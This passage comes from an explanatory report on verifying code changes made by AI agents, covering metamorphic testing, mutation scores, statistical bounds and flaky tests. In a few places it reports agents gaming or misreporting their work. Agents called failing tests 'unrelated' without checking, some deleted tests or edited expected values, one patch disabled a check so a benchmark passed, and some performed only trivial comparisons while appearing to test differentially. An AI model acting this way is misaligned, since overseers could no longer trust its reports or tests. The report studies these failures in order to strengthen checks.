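A third relation uses the fact that 7.5% of $40 is exactly $3. Adding $40 to the price of one line should therefore add exactly $3.00 to the tax. The table applies all three relations to four versions of the program:

| Version | Reversing the lines | Billing lines separately | Adding $40 to a line |
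|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Rounds once, on the total | Holds | **Fails** | Holds |
| Charges no tax | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |
| Rounds each line down | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last version satisfies all three relations on every invoice, but for two lines of $1.15 it charges $0.16, where the old code charges $0.18. So a program that satisfies every relation on every input may not be equivalent to the old one.

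A relation can still greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed with the old version. Suppose both versions satisfy the separate-billing relation on every invoice. The tax on any invoice is then the sum of the taxes on its lines, so if the versions agree on all one-line invoices, they agree on all the others too. With prices up to $100.00, that takes only 10,000 comparisons, however many lines an invoice can have. The comparison would catch the version that rounds down as soon as it reached a price of seven cents. But tests can check the relation itself on only a sample of invoices, so they could still miss a fault that appears only on unusual ones.

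### Finding relations

Most relations come from people who know the field. They can look for changes to the input that should leave the output unchanged or alter it predictably. In a shop's search page, for example, adding a filter should never add results. In the invoice program, the tax on a refund should be the negative of the tax on the original invoice. That relation is useful for the refund bug described earlier, because the old program's refunds are wrong and cannot serve as the standard.

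Language models can suggest relations too. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) describes a process in which the model first derives several relations from the program's specification alone. It then receives the code and some examples, and writes executable tests. Withholding the code during the first step is sensible, because a model that has read a faulty program may propose relations that the program satisfies despite the fault.

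A suggested relation can sound plausible but be false. For example, a model might suggest that doubling a price doubles the tax, but the old code charges $0.08 on a line of $1.12 and $0.17 on a line of $2.24. A test based on this relation would wrongly flag correct refactorings.

Running each suggested relation on the old version first will expose many such mistakes if the inputs are varied enough. If every test price were a multiple of $2, nothing would need rounding, and the doubling relation would appear to hold. When a relation fails on the old version, a person has to find out why. The correct refund relation would also fail there, because the old refund code has a bug.

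### Choosing between the three methods

| | Differential test | Snapshot test | Metamorphic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful when | Both versions can run and the team wants to try many inputs | The old version is slow, or will soon be unavailable | The old version gives wrong answers or none |
| What it needs | Both versions, matching environments and a supply of inputs | Saved output from the old version, and an owner who is not the author of the change | The new version, and a relation that the team has good reason to believe |
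| What it detects | Any difference in the recorded behavior on the inputs tried | Any difference from the saved output on the recorded inputs | Results that break the relation, including mistakes that the old version also made |
| What it misses | Differences on other inputs, and mistakes that both versions share | Differences on inputs that nobody recorded, mistakes already in the snapshot, and regressions that somebody accepted in an update | Wrong results that satisfy the relation |
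| The rounding fault | Found on about a third of random three-line invoices | Found if the team recorded a suitable invoice and nobody updated the snapshot | Found by billing lines separately, missed by reversing them |

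## Measuring what a passing check could have missed

When a comparison finds no difference, either the old and new code behave alike or the check was too weak to detect the difference. In the earlier example, a team had 1,000 changes and a check that caught 80% of the faulty ones. A real team rarely knows what share its check catches, but it can measure how much of a change the check exercised, and it can sometimes put a limit on how often the two versions differ.

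### Confirming that the check ran

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate meant to block faulty releases of a monitoring system. A database that its tests read was not ready, so neither of its two tests for false positives ran, and only six of the eight tests in another group ran. The gate counted failures only among the tests that produced a result, found none, and passed. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign was that the gate finished quickly, in 48 seconds.

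The same could happen when a tool compares old and new code. If it pairs functions by name and the agent has renamed them all, it may find nothing to compare and report no differences. Jeon fixed the gate by comparing the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run, and by making the gate fail whenever the result was inconclusive. Jeon also recommends testing a gate on a case where every test fails to run, because a rule that only counts violations will pass that case.

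Coverage statistics can be misleading if they leave out test suites that did not run. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), a DeepSeek model's test suites covered nearly 100% of the lines when they ran, but for 75% to 93% of the classes they did not run.

### Lines run, results compared, faults detected

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. In a refactoring, coverage matters most for the lines the agent removed from the old version and the lines it added to the new one. If the test inputs never reach a changed line, a passing check provides no evidence about that line.

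However, a test can run a line of code without checking its result. For example, a test could call the invoice program with three $1.10 items and check only that it doesn't crash. The test would run every line of the tax calculation, so coverage would be 100%, but it would pass no matter what tax the program charged.

Checked coverage is meant to exclude such cases by counting a statement only if it runs and influences a value that a test checks. According to *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022), the researchers who introduced the measure found that, on average, 24% of the statements that ran did not influence anything the tests checked.

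The mutation score is a more direct measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is "killed" if it makes a test fail and "survives" otherwise. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The table shows three tests and four mutants of the old invoice program. Each test compares the exact tax and has full coverage because it runs the whole tax calculation.

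| Inserted fault | One line of $10.00, expects $0.75 | Three lines of $1.10, expects $0.24 | Two lines of $1.15, expects $0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges no tax | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Uses a rate of 7.4% | Killed ($0.74) | Survives | Survives |
| Rounds once, on the total | Survives | Killed ($0.25) | Killed ($0.17) |
| Rounds each line down | Survives | Survives | Killed ($0.16) |
| Mutation score | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

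Together, the three tests kill all four mutants. With a comparator that accepts differences of up to one cent, they would kill only two, because the wrong rate and the single rounding step each change the tax by one cent. A mutation score therefore measures the inputs and the comparator together. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) argue more generally that researchers can't judge a set of tests separately from the oracle that decides whether they pass.

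A team can use mutants to test a comparison of old and new code as well:

1. Run the comparison on the agent's version. If it fails, deal with the difference first.
2. Insert one small fault into the lines the agent changed.
3. Rerun the comparison with the same inputs and comparators, and note whether it reports a difference.
4. Repeat with other faults, then examine the ones that survived.

Each inserted fault requires another run of the checks, which can be slow, but inserting faults only in the changed lines keeps the number of runs manageable. A perfect score may be impossible because some inserted faults don't change the program's behavior.

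### Why a checked line can still hide a fault

A test can miss a fault in a statement even when that statement influences a result the test checks. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns true if two intervals touch but do not overlap. Its test tries 0–10 with 10–20, which touch, and 0–10 with 5–20, which overlap. If a fault makes the function treat every pair as touching, the test still passes, because the function also checks for overlap and so still returns false for the overlapping pair.

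Adding a third pair, 0–10 with 15–20, exposes the fault, because these intervals don't overlap but the broken function returns true. The new test doesn't increase coverage, because the first two tests had between them already taken every branch it takes.

The researchers built Veritas, a tool that applies this idea to every decision in a program by forcing it to go the other way and rerunning the tests that reach it. In eleven open-source Java projects, 18% of the outcomes that the tests covered could be reversed without any test failing. Of the 22 reversals the researchers examined, half needed a new input rather than a stricter check to be caught, and about a third left the program's results unchanged, so no test could have caught them.

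The remaining gaps seem to matter. Separately inserted faults were more likely to go undetected in code that depended on an unnoticed outcome than in code that depended on a checked one, by 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points depending on the project.

### What the scores predict

Earlier research supports using mutation scores rather than coverage to judge a test suite. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), this research found that coverage is only weakly related to finding faults once the number of tests is held constant, whereas suites that kill more mutants also tend to detect more real faults.

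For *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had eleven language models write more than 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage (the share of decision outcomes that the tests reach) also found more of the real bugs. The correlation with bugs found was 0.86 for both branch coverage and mutation score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But among test suites from any single model, both correlations were weak.

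A mutation score may help a team choose which model should write its tests, but it is a poor guide to which of that model's test suites is better. It also doesn't estimate how many of an agent's mistakes the tests will catch, because a mutant typically differs from the original code in one small place, while an agent may misunderstand the whole task. The surviving mutants are more useful than the score, since each one points to a behavior that could change unnoticed.

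### How many matching inputs are enough

By testing on inputs from real use, a team can learn something about faults it has not thought of. Let p be the share of real inputs on which the old and new versions behave differently. If the team draws n inputs independently from real use, the chance that the versions agree on all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True difference rate | 300 inputs all agree | 3,000 inputs all agree | 30,000 inputs all agree |
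|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |

If the versions differ on one real invoice in 1,000, a check of 300 invoices will usually pass, while one of 3,000 will usually fail.

To get a general rule, find the difference rate at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n inputs show no difference, the team can say with 95% confidence that the difference rate is below about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95% of samples of n inputs would have revealed a difference.

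After 3,000 matching invoices, the bound is one differing invoice in 1,000, so a company that sends a million invoices a month could still be sending almost 1,000 that differ. To lower the bound to ten a month, it would need 300,000 matching invoices.

### When the bound doesn't hold

The bound applies to future use only if the test inputs come from the same mix. If a generator produces a million invoices but no refunds, and the versions agree on all of them, the bound for that generator's invoices is three in a million, but there is no bound for refunds. Generated inputs may still be better at finding faults, since they reach combinations that are rare in practice. A team can use them to look for differences, and use a random sample of real inputs to estimate how common any remaining differences are.

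The same goes for coverage-guided fuzzing, which chooses each input partly based on earlier ones, and for existing tests, which developers chose deliberately. Ten thousand passing tests of either kind do not give a bound of 3 in 10,000.

A passing check can miss more when its inputs are clustered. If 3,000 invoices come from 30 randomly chosen customers, 100 from each, and a fault affects either all of a customer's invoices or none, the team has in effect made 30 draws, not 3,000. The bound is then about 10% of customers instead of 0.1% of invoices. Taking the first 1% of a file, as some Google engineers surveyed by Gulzar and colleagues did, can have this effect if the file is sorted by customer or date.

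Real use can also change, for example when a company whose tax amounts never needed rounding introduces a price of $1.10.

Rare but important inputs need their own sample. If one invoice in 500 is a refund, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about six refunds. Drawing 300 refunds separately and finding no difference would put an upper bound of about 1% on the difference rate among refunds.

The bound applies to one attempt. If an agent can keep resubmitting until it passes, some faulty versions will get through by luck, even if the team draws new inputs each time. Suppose an agent submits 20 faulty versions, each with a 5% chance of passing on new inputs. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same inputs makes this worse, because the agent can fix only the cases it has seen fail. A team that allows retries should count them and use a larger sample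 for the final check.

A clean run also bounds only the differences that the check records.

### How much existing tests leave unchecked

A project's existing tests can miss a lot, as Dristi and Dwyer found with refactored programming exercises. Two studies of bug fixes show how much can go unnoticed in real projects.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches that three AI tools wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the projects' developers edited when they fixed the issue themselves. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

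They then used a tool called PatchDiff to compare each patch with the developers' fix:

1. PatchDiff finds functions that lead to the patched code and that the project's tests already call.
2. It gives a language model both patches and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each promising test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unreliable results.

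The tool found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%), and running all the developers' tests would have missed 215 of them. The 29.6% rate is close to the 28.4% that Kachroo and colleagues found with different patches and a different tool.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else.

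One of these involved SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. In a mode that leaves expressions unevaluated, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The AI tool's patch turned off the check for imaginary numbers in that mode. SymPy then accepted ordinary points and the benchmark's tests passed, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected. Comparing the patched program with the old one on such a point would have caught the fault, because the old program raised an error.

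In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) split each of 6,728 successful patches by 18 newer models into blocks of neighboring lines, then undid one block at a time. If the benchmark's tests still passed without a block, that block was not needed to pass them.

The tests still passed without about a quarter of the agents' code blocks (3,987 in all) and 33% of those in the developers' own patches. The researchers then had a language model write short scripts that called the affected code, and ran them with and without each block. Undoing the block changed behavior in ways the tests had missed in 3,151 of 3,559 cases for agents (89%) and 363 of 432 for developers (84%).

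To find out whether anyone wanted this behavior, the researchers ran the same scripts on the developers' patch:

| What the scripts found for the agents' 3,559 blocks | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' patch behaved like the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| The developers' patch behaved like the agent's patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Mixed results, or the developers' patch matched neither | 302 | 8.5% |
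| Undoing the block made no visible difference | 408 | 11.5% |

The first row is mostly useful behavior that no test protects, so a later refactoring could remove it and still pass. The second row is changes that the developers did not make and that passed the tests. Some may be harmless or improvements, but someone should decide that deliberately. Comparing the old and new code can reveal these changes if the inputs reach them.

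The percentages for developers are similar, so the main problem is probably weak tests rather than unusually careless agents. A project's test suite is therefore a poor substitute for running the two versions side by side, even when people wrote all the tests.

### When the same agent writes the code and the test

Goel and colleagues also found that tests written by agents caught most of the faults they inserted into patched code. Of 1,962 faults across 271 tasks, the tests that agents added caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the files that agents had edited and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed.

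But every patch in that experiment had already passed the benchmark, so the agents were mostly writing tests for working code. When the code is wrong, a test based on it can pass only if the mistake is present, as in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a Java library function that compares two pieces of text. It should return true whenever the characters match, but the buggy version returned false if the two texts had different types. A language model given the correct code wrote a test that expected "abc" to equal "abc" in another type, but when given the buggy code, it wrote a test that expected them to be unequal. When the models were given buggy code, coverage barely predicted which tests would find the bug.

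Models can also make the opposite mistake and test for behavior that the program doesn't have. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* describes a program that counts distinct strings. The researchers changed it to ignore the last string and asked GPT-5.2 to write tests for the new version. One test supplied ten different strings and checked for the answer 10, although the new version would return 9. Across the study, 23,977 tests failed on altered programs, and more than 99% of them passed on the originals. The researchers think the models were following patterns from their training data. If so, the risk would be particularly high for a company's unusual but deliberate business rules, since a model may test for the more common rule instead.

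Many agent-written tests check very little. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined agents' edits to 86,156 test files on GitHub. In 80.2% of cases, the added lines had no assertion (a statement that checks a result) or only a weak one, such as checking that a result exists.

That figure overstates the problem somewhat because the researchers looked only at added lines, and an agent that edits one line of an existing test file may leave good assertions around it. They also counted snapshot comparisons as weak, though this barely changed the total. The figures for new files are more informative. The share containing strong assertions, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, so current agents may do better. A strong assertion can still contain the wrong expected value, and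 the study did not check for this.

### Why asking for a second version doesn't help much

The agent could write the program twice and compare the results, which is the pseudo-oracle from the first section, but this works only if the two versions do not share a mistake.

An experiment from September 2026 suggests that agents are bad at this. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for the Zstd compression format from its published description. The experiment used 26 prompts, most of which named a testing method or tool, with 80 runs per prompt at each of two effort levels. The programs were then evaluated with hidden tests.

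Agents told to use differential testing did third worst. They were slightly above average at high effort but far below it at medium effort. None of them built two full versions. They compared something in 135 of the 160 runs, but the comparison was usually trivial. Where a comparison might have caught a bug, they generally wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies.

Other methods from this report fared little better:

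- **Metamorphic testing:** Agents chose some sensible relations. For example, adding a section that Zstd readers are supposed to skip should not change the output. But these relations rarely involved the parts of the program that agents got wrong.
- **Snapshot testing:** Agents hardly used the snapshot tool Insta and mostly wrote ordinary tests.
- **Mutation testing:** Few agents really did it. Most wrote ordinary tests and altered a little code along the way.

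Agents with no testing instructions did better than most of those with them. The ranking is weak evidence, because the experiment covered one main task and many of the differences may be due to chance. The experiment also measured how agents use these methods more than how well the methods work. Even so, it shows that telling an agent to use differential testing does not guarantee that the agent has done it.

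A test can look thorough and still miss the bug it was meant to catch. Zstd stores some data in reverse order. In one case, an agent recognized this as a likely source of bugs, worked out the rule separately, wrote a test, and reviewed its code afterwards. The program still had the order wrong, but the test passed because its data read the same forwards and backwards.

An old version avoids this problem because it predates the agent's work. If an agent refactored a working Zstd program and reversed the order by mistake, the old version would still use the correct order, and the two programs' outputs would differ on almost any data that wasn't symmetrical.

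The protection disappears if the two versions share code that the agent has edited. For example, if the agent breaks a rounding function in a common library and the old invoice program loads the new copy, both versions will charge the same wrong tax. The check should build the old version, including its libraries, from the files as they were before the change.

The old version supplies the expected results, but somebody still has to choose the inputs and the comparator. An agent that wrongly believes the rounding step doesn't matter may test only one-line invoices or allow a difference of one cent. It is safer for a person, or a process the agent can't alter, to make both choices before the agent begins. The agent can still suggest extra inputs within the agreed scope, as long as it can't remove the original ones, because extra inputs can reveal more differences but can't hide any.

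## Flaky results and false alarms

A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code. A comparison of old and new code can be flaky too, because many programs don't produce the same output twice. If the invoice program prints the time on every invoice, two runs of the old version will differ, and a strict comparison will fail every change. These alarms come from variation unrelated to the change, unlike those set off by intended changes, which the next section covers.

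### Where the variation comes from

| Source | How the same invoice program can disagree with itself |
|---|---|
| Time | One run happens before midnight and the other after, so the due dates differ |
| Random numbers | Each invoice gets a random reference number |
| Thread order | Two parts of the program run at once and write to the log in whichever order they finish |
| Unordered collections | The database returns customers in no guaranteed order |
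| Network | A currency service answers in one run and times out in the next |
| Shared state | One test leaves a discount switched on, and the next test runs with it |
| Floating-point differences | Parallel code adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digit |
| Language models | A model words a payment reminder differently each time |

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of 201 likely fixes for flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. The three main causes of flakiness were tests that don't wait properly for something to finish, threads that run in an unpredictable order, and tests whose results depend on the order they run in.

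The mix of causes varies with the software. For *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had two language models write tests for four database systems and found 115 flaky ones. Of these, 72 relied on the database returning results in an order it doesn't guarantee.

Whether a test is flaky can depend on the project it runs in as well as on its code. OpenStack is a family of cloud-computing projects that share many tests. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some of these projects and stable in others. Reading a test therefore isn't always enough to tell whether it will be reliable.

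### How common flaky results are

The best-known figures on flaky tests are old and come from Google. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of the company's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness. Of the cases where a passing test started to fail, 84% involved a flaky test. A later Google post counted about 63,000 tests with a flaky run in one week, under 2% of the total, and found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky.

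*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied 1,960 open-source Java projects from September 2023 to August 2024. A build is one automated run that compiles or tests the code. Developers reran 52,610 builds, not counting those that had only been waiting for approval, and 67.7% of these both succeeded and failed on the same code. These flaky builds made up about 0.7% of all builds, but developers never reran most of the others, so the true rate could be higher. Just over half of the projects had at least one flaky build.

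Tests written by language models seem to be somewhat flakier than existing ones, though the evidence is thin. Berndt and colleagues ran existing tests and tests generated by two models 30 times each. In SAP HANA, a commercial database, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with about 0.3% of the generated tests that passed. In MySQL, 0.61% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with 0.18% of one model's tests and 0.71% of the other's. The other two databases had no flaky tests among more than 600,000 existing ones, but the models generated nearly a hundred flaky tests for them. The numbers are small, and both models date from 2024.

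When the researchers gave the models example tests containing a check that failed half the time, the models copied that check into two-thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. Teams therefore have good reason to repair flaky tests before asking an agent to write more.

Agents' pull requests show a similar tendency. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, searched Python test files for patterns that often cause flakiness, such as random numbers and file access. They found 0.44 such patterns per file in agents' tests and 0.30 in people's. The study reports no results from running these tests, so it measured the risk of flakiness rather than how often it occurred.

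### What retrying costs

Low failure rates in individual tests add up. Suppose a check consists of 100 tests, and each fails at random 1% of the time. The chance that all of them pass on a good change is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of runs on good changes show at least one failure.

This assumes that the tests fail independently, which they often don't. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of flaky tests fail in clusters, which average 13.5 tests each. Clustered failures affect fewer runs. If all 100 tests failed together 1% of the time, only 1% of runs would show a failure. But clustering also makes retries less useful, because three attempts during the same network outage will probably all fail.

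According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), the usual remedy is to rerun a failed test and accept the result if one rerun passes. This works very well against noise because, if the attempts are independent, a test that fails 1% of the time will fail three times in a row only once in a million.

Rejecting a change only after three failures in a row filters out real intermittent faults just as effectively as false alarms. Suppose an agent's refactoring lets two threads update the same invoice total, and the total comes out wrong in 10% of runs. The chance of three wrong totals in a row is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the check accepts the change 99.9% of the time.

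| How often the fault appears | Accepted after one attempt | Accepted if any of three attempts passes | Accepted if any of six attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 90% of runs | 10% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| Every run | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matches the practice of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* that Chromium's system reruns a failing test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and doesn't block the build.

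Ignoring tests with a history of flakiness is no safer. In Chromium, tests that had been flaky at some point caught more than a third of the detected regressions. Haben and colleagues also tried tools that predict which tests are flaky. When the tools labeled a test flaky, they were right 99.2% of the time, but ignoring those tests' failures would have meant missing 76.2% of the regressions. Nearly all the failures were noise, so a tool could wrongly dismiss most of the few real ones and still look accurate.

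Reruns are more useful for measuring how often a failure occurs than for dismissing it. A team would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the faulty invoice total at least once. It would then need to know how often the old version fails, since the agent may not have caused a failure that both versions share.

### Running old against old

The first step is therefore to run the old version against itself, as suggested earlier for any input that produces a difference in differential testing. Any difference between two copies of the same program is noise. If a test fails in one of 100 runs of the old version and ten of 100 runs of the new one, the change has probably made something worse, even though the test was already flaky.

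A quicker method is to rerun only the tests that show a difference. Testora, the tool described in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), reruns them on both versions and discards any difference that disappears. This removes most noise with little computation, but it would also discard the faulty invoice total nine times out of ten.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) measures the noise continuously. It sends a copy of every request to three running programs: the new version (the "candidate") and two copies of the old one (the "primary" and "secondary"). For each part of the response, Diffy counts how often the two old copies differ and how often the new version differs from the primary. If the two rates are roughly the same, it treats the differences as noise.

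Suppose the invoice program also adds a link to a customer survey on half of all invoices, chosen at random. For 1,000 three-line invoices, Diffy might find:

| Part of the invoice | Old differs from old | New differs from old | Diffy's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of printing | 1,000 | 1,000 | Noise |
| Survey link | About 500 | About 500 | Noise |
| Tax | 0 | About 330 | Possible regression |

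Diffy has to compare rates over many requests because single requests are misleading. On about a quarter of the invoices, the two old copies happen to agree about the survey link while the new version differs. Each of these 250 invoices, checked on its own, would seem to show a regression.

The subtraction can hide a fault in any part of the output that was already noisy. If the new version printed the wrong year, the time would still differ on all 1,000 invoices, as before. If it added the survey link to every invoice, it would still disagree with the old version about 500 times, since the old version adds the link to only half. Diffy would miss both faults. It can also miss a small rise in a rate of disagreement that was already high.

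The old copies must run under the same conditions as the new version, or the comparison will pick up differences between machines. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests behind 1,929 recorded verdicts on code by AI agents, six times each. In 23 cases, all six reruns contradicted the recorded verdict, but seven of those contradictions did not recur on a second machine.

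### Removing the variation

Once a team knows which parts of the output vary, it can try to hold them still.

Fixing the clock and the random seed gives both versions the same date and the same random numbers. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The check then covers only that date and that sequence. If the clock is always set to March 10, the check will miss an error in how the new code calculates due dates at the end of February, so the team should repeat the check with several dates and seeds. Fixed seeds can also cause false alarms. If the new code draws one extra random number, every later draw shifts, even though the results are just as random as before.

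**Recording and replaying external calls**, described earlier as a safeguard for live traffic, also removes noise, because the new version gets the same replies from outside services that the old one got. In a talk abstract, Netflix engineer Fernandez-Ivern describes "zero-noise diffs", which control for services that may respond differently to a repeated request. Replay doesn't show how the new code handles a slow or missing reply, because the recording always contains one. Facebook (2021) notes a related problem with stand-ins for real services, which imitate only some of those services' behavior and so let some bugs through.

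Cutting off the network can also make good code fail. Ding and colleagues tested an offline setup that contained only the libraries a reference solution needed. They chose tasks where this restriction was likely to matter, and the setup rejected six of 15 patches that had passed before. All six passed again once they supplied the library versions that the patches used.

Masking an unstable field also hides any fault in it, as with the due dates earlier, but a team can often use a looser rule instead. For example, the check can require the time on an invoice to fall between the start and end of the test run. It can also replace the first random reference number in each output with "ID1", the second with "ID2", and so on. The check then ignores the numbers themselves but still fails if an invoice and its receipt have different ones.

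### Comparing distributions

Some outputs are supposed to vary, such as whether an invoice includes the survey link or how a language model words a payment reminder. A team can run the old and new versions of the code many times and compare how often a given feature appears in the output. This would catch the new version that adds the survey link to every invoice, because the share of invoices with the link would rise from 50% to 100%.

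Smaller shifts take many more runs to detect. Suppose the old program's reminders state the right amount 95% of the time and the new program's only 90%. The team needs about 430 reminders from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, reduces the number of runs with sequential analysis, which assesses results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

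Equal shares can hide a change for individual customers. If the new version gave the survey link to the same half of customers every time, the overall share would stay at 50%. The team would notice only by comparing the shares for each customer or group of customers.

### How a noisy check loses its authority

People stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false. Micco wrote that developers at Google quite commonly ignored legitimate failures in flaky tests, and sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky only to find out later that their code had caused it. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Micco admitted that this encouraged developers to leave flaky tests unfixed.

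An engineer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) liked a system that rated how flaky each test was. With a test rated 90% flaky, the engineer said, "you can just go on with your day". If that rating means that nine in ten failures are noise, an engineer who follows this advice will also ignore the one that is real. OpenStack developers can rerun a failed build by typing "recheck", and Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier study that found rechecks in 55% of 41,868 code reviews.

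Coding agents dismiss failures too. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents a series of requests to extend the same feature. In 367 cases, the agent finished a step while its own last test was failing. In 321 of these (87.5%), it said the failure was unrelated or had existed before, but it had first run the test on the code it started from in only 23 of those.

The agents weren't always wrong to carry on after a failing test. Hidden tests of the new behavior passed in 45.2% of the steps that ended with a failing test and 52.7% of those that ended with a passing one, so the agents' own tests were poor evidence of whether the new behavior worked. The study doesn't show that the agents learned to carry on because of flaky tests.

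An agent can also mistake a random failure for proof that its code is wrong. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026) argues that such an agent may "fix" working code or abandon a correct solution. If the test then happens to pass, the agent credits its last edit. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements of how often it happens.

The most drastic response to a noisy check is to disable it. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites reports of agents that deleted failing tests or edited the expected values. But in its own data, it detected no difference between agents and people in how often they removed or rewrote an assertion when modifying tests. It couldn't distinguish harmless rewrites from ones that weakened a test, so it remains unclear whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

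Many teams instead quarantine flaky tests, so that the tests don't block changes while somebody repairs them. Micco warned that this could easily mask a real fault in the program. tianpan.co describes such a case at the software company Kong, which had agents work on its fifteen flakiest tests. Two of the tests were failing because of real bugs, one of them a timing fault in a component that handles logins. A quarantined test should therefore count as a missing check rather than a passing one.

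To keep a check authoritative, the team can stop the agent from deciding which failures to dismiss. An automated process can run each failing test 30 times on both the old and new versions of the code and report the counts. If the test never fails on the old version but fails 12 times on the new one, the process should block the change. If it fails twice on the old version and four times on the new one, the result is inconclusive, and the team needs to run the test more times or have a person look at it.

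## Telling intended changes from regressions

Removing the noise leaves only the differences that a change really caused, but it doesn't show whether anybody wanted them. In the invoice example, the old code charges $0.24 on three lines of $1.10. Whether a charge of $0.25 is a fault depends on what the developer asked for:

| Request | New code charges $0.24 | New code charges $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
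| "Tidy this function" | Correct | Regression |
| "Round tax on the total" | The agent did not do the job | Correct |

A comparison with the old code passes a version that produces $0.24 and fails one that produces $0.25, whatever the request. That is correct for the first request but wrong for the second, which asked for the change to $0.25.

A refactoring requires no judgment about intent, but for a bug fix or a new feature, someone has to work out which changes in behavior the request called for. A bug condition, described earlier, identifies these changes precisely, but requests are often just a sentence or two of ordinary prose. Several recent tools use a language model to infer intent from that text.

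### Better inputs also find more intended changes

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, measured how often a plain comparison flags good changes. They collected 385 patches for 118 memory faults in 40 open-source projects, all of which stopped the original crash. Of these, 134 were the developers' own fixes or equivalent to them, and 251 were incorrect patches made by slightly altering the developers' fixes. They ran each patched program and the vulnerable original on inputs that did not crash the original, and flagged any patch that changed the program's behavior.

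| Where the inputs came from | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small alterations to the input that caused the crash | 10% | 6% |
| A language model that had read the code and the crash report | 46% | 16% |
| A model's predictions of how this particular patch might go wrong | 64% | 18% |
| The predictions for all the patches, pooled | 71% | 30% |

Pooling the predictions caught another 7% of the wrong patches but flagged another 12% of the correct ones. Better inputs expose more of a patch's changes, including those the developers intended.

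One of the flagged fixes was in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. When a result code was zero, the old program discarded a file record and then tried to use it, which caused the crash. When the code was negative, which signals an error, the program continued anyway. The developers replaced the test for zero with a test for a negative number. This stopped the crash, but it also changed behavior on inputs that had never crashed, because the program now reported errors it used to ignore.

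Intended changes may not explain all the false alarms. The tool compared the values a program wrote to memory inside the patched function, so it could also flag internal differences that no user would notice. Sarker and Lahiri recommend that developers treat each flag as a reason to look at the input that produced it, rather than as grounds for rejecting the patch.

### Testora: judging a difference against the pull request

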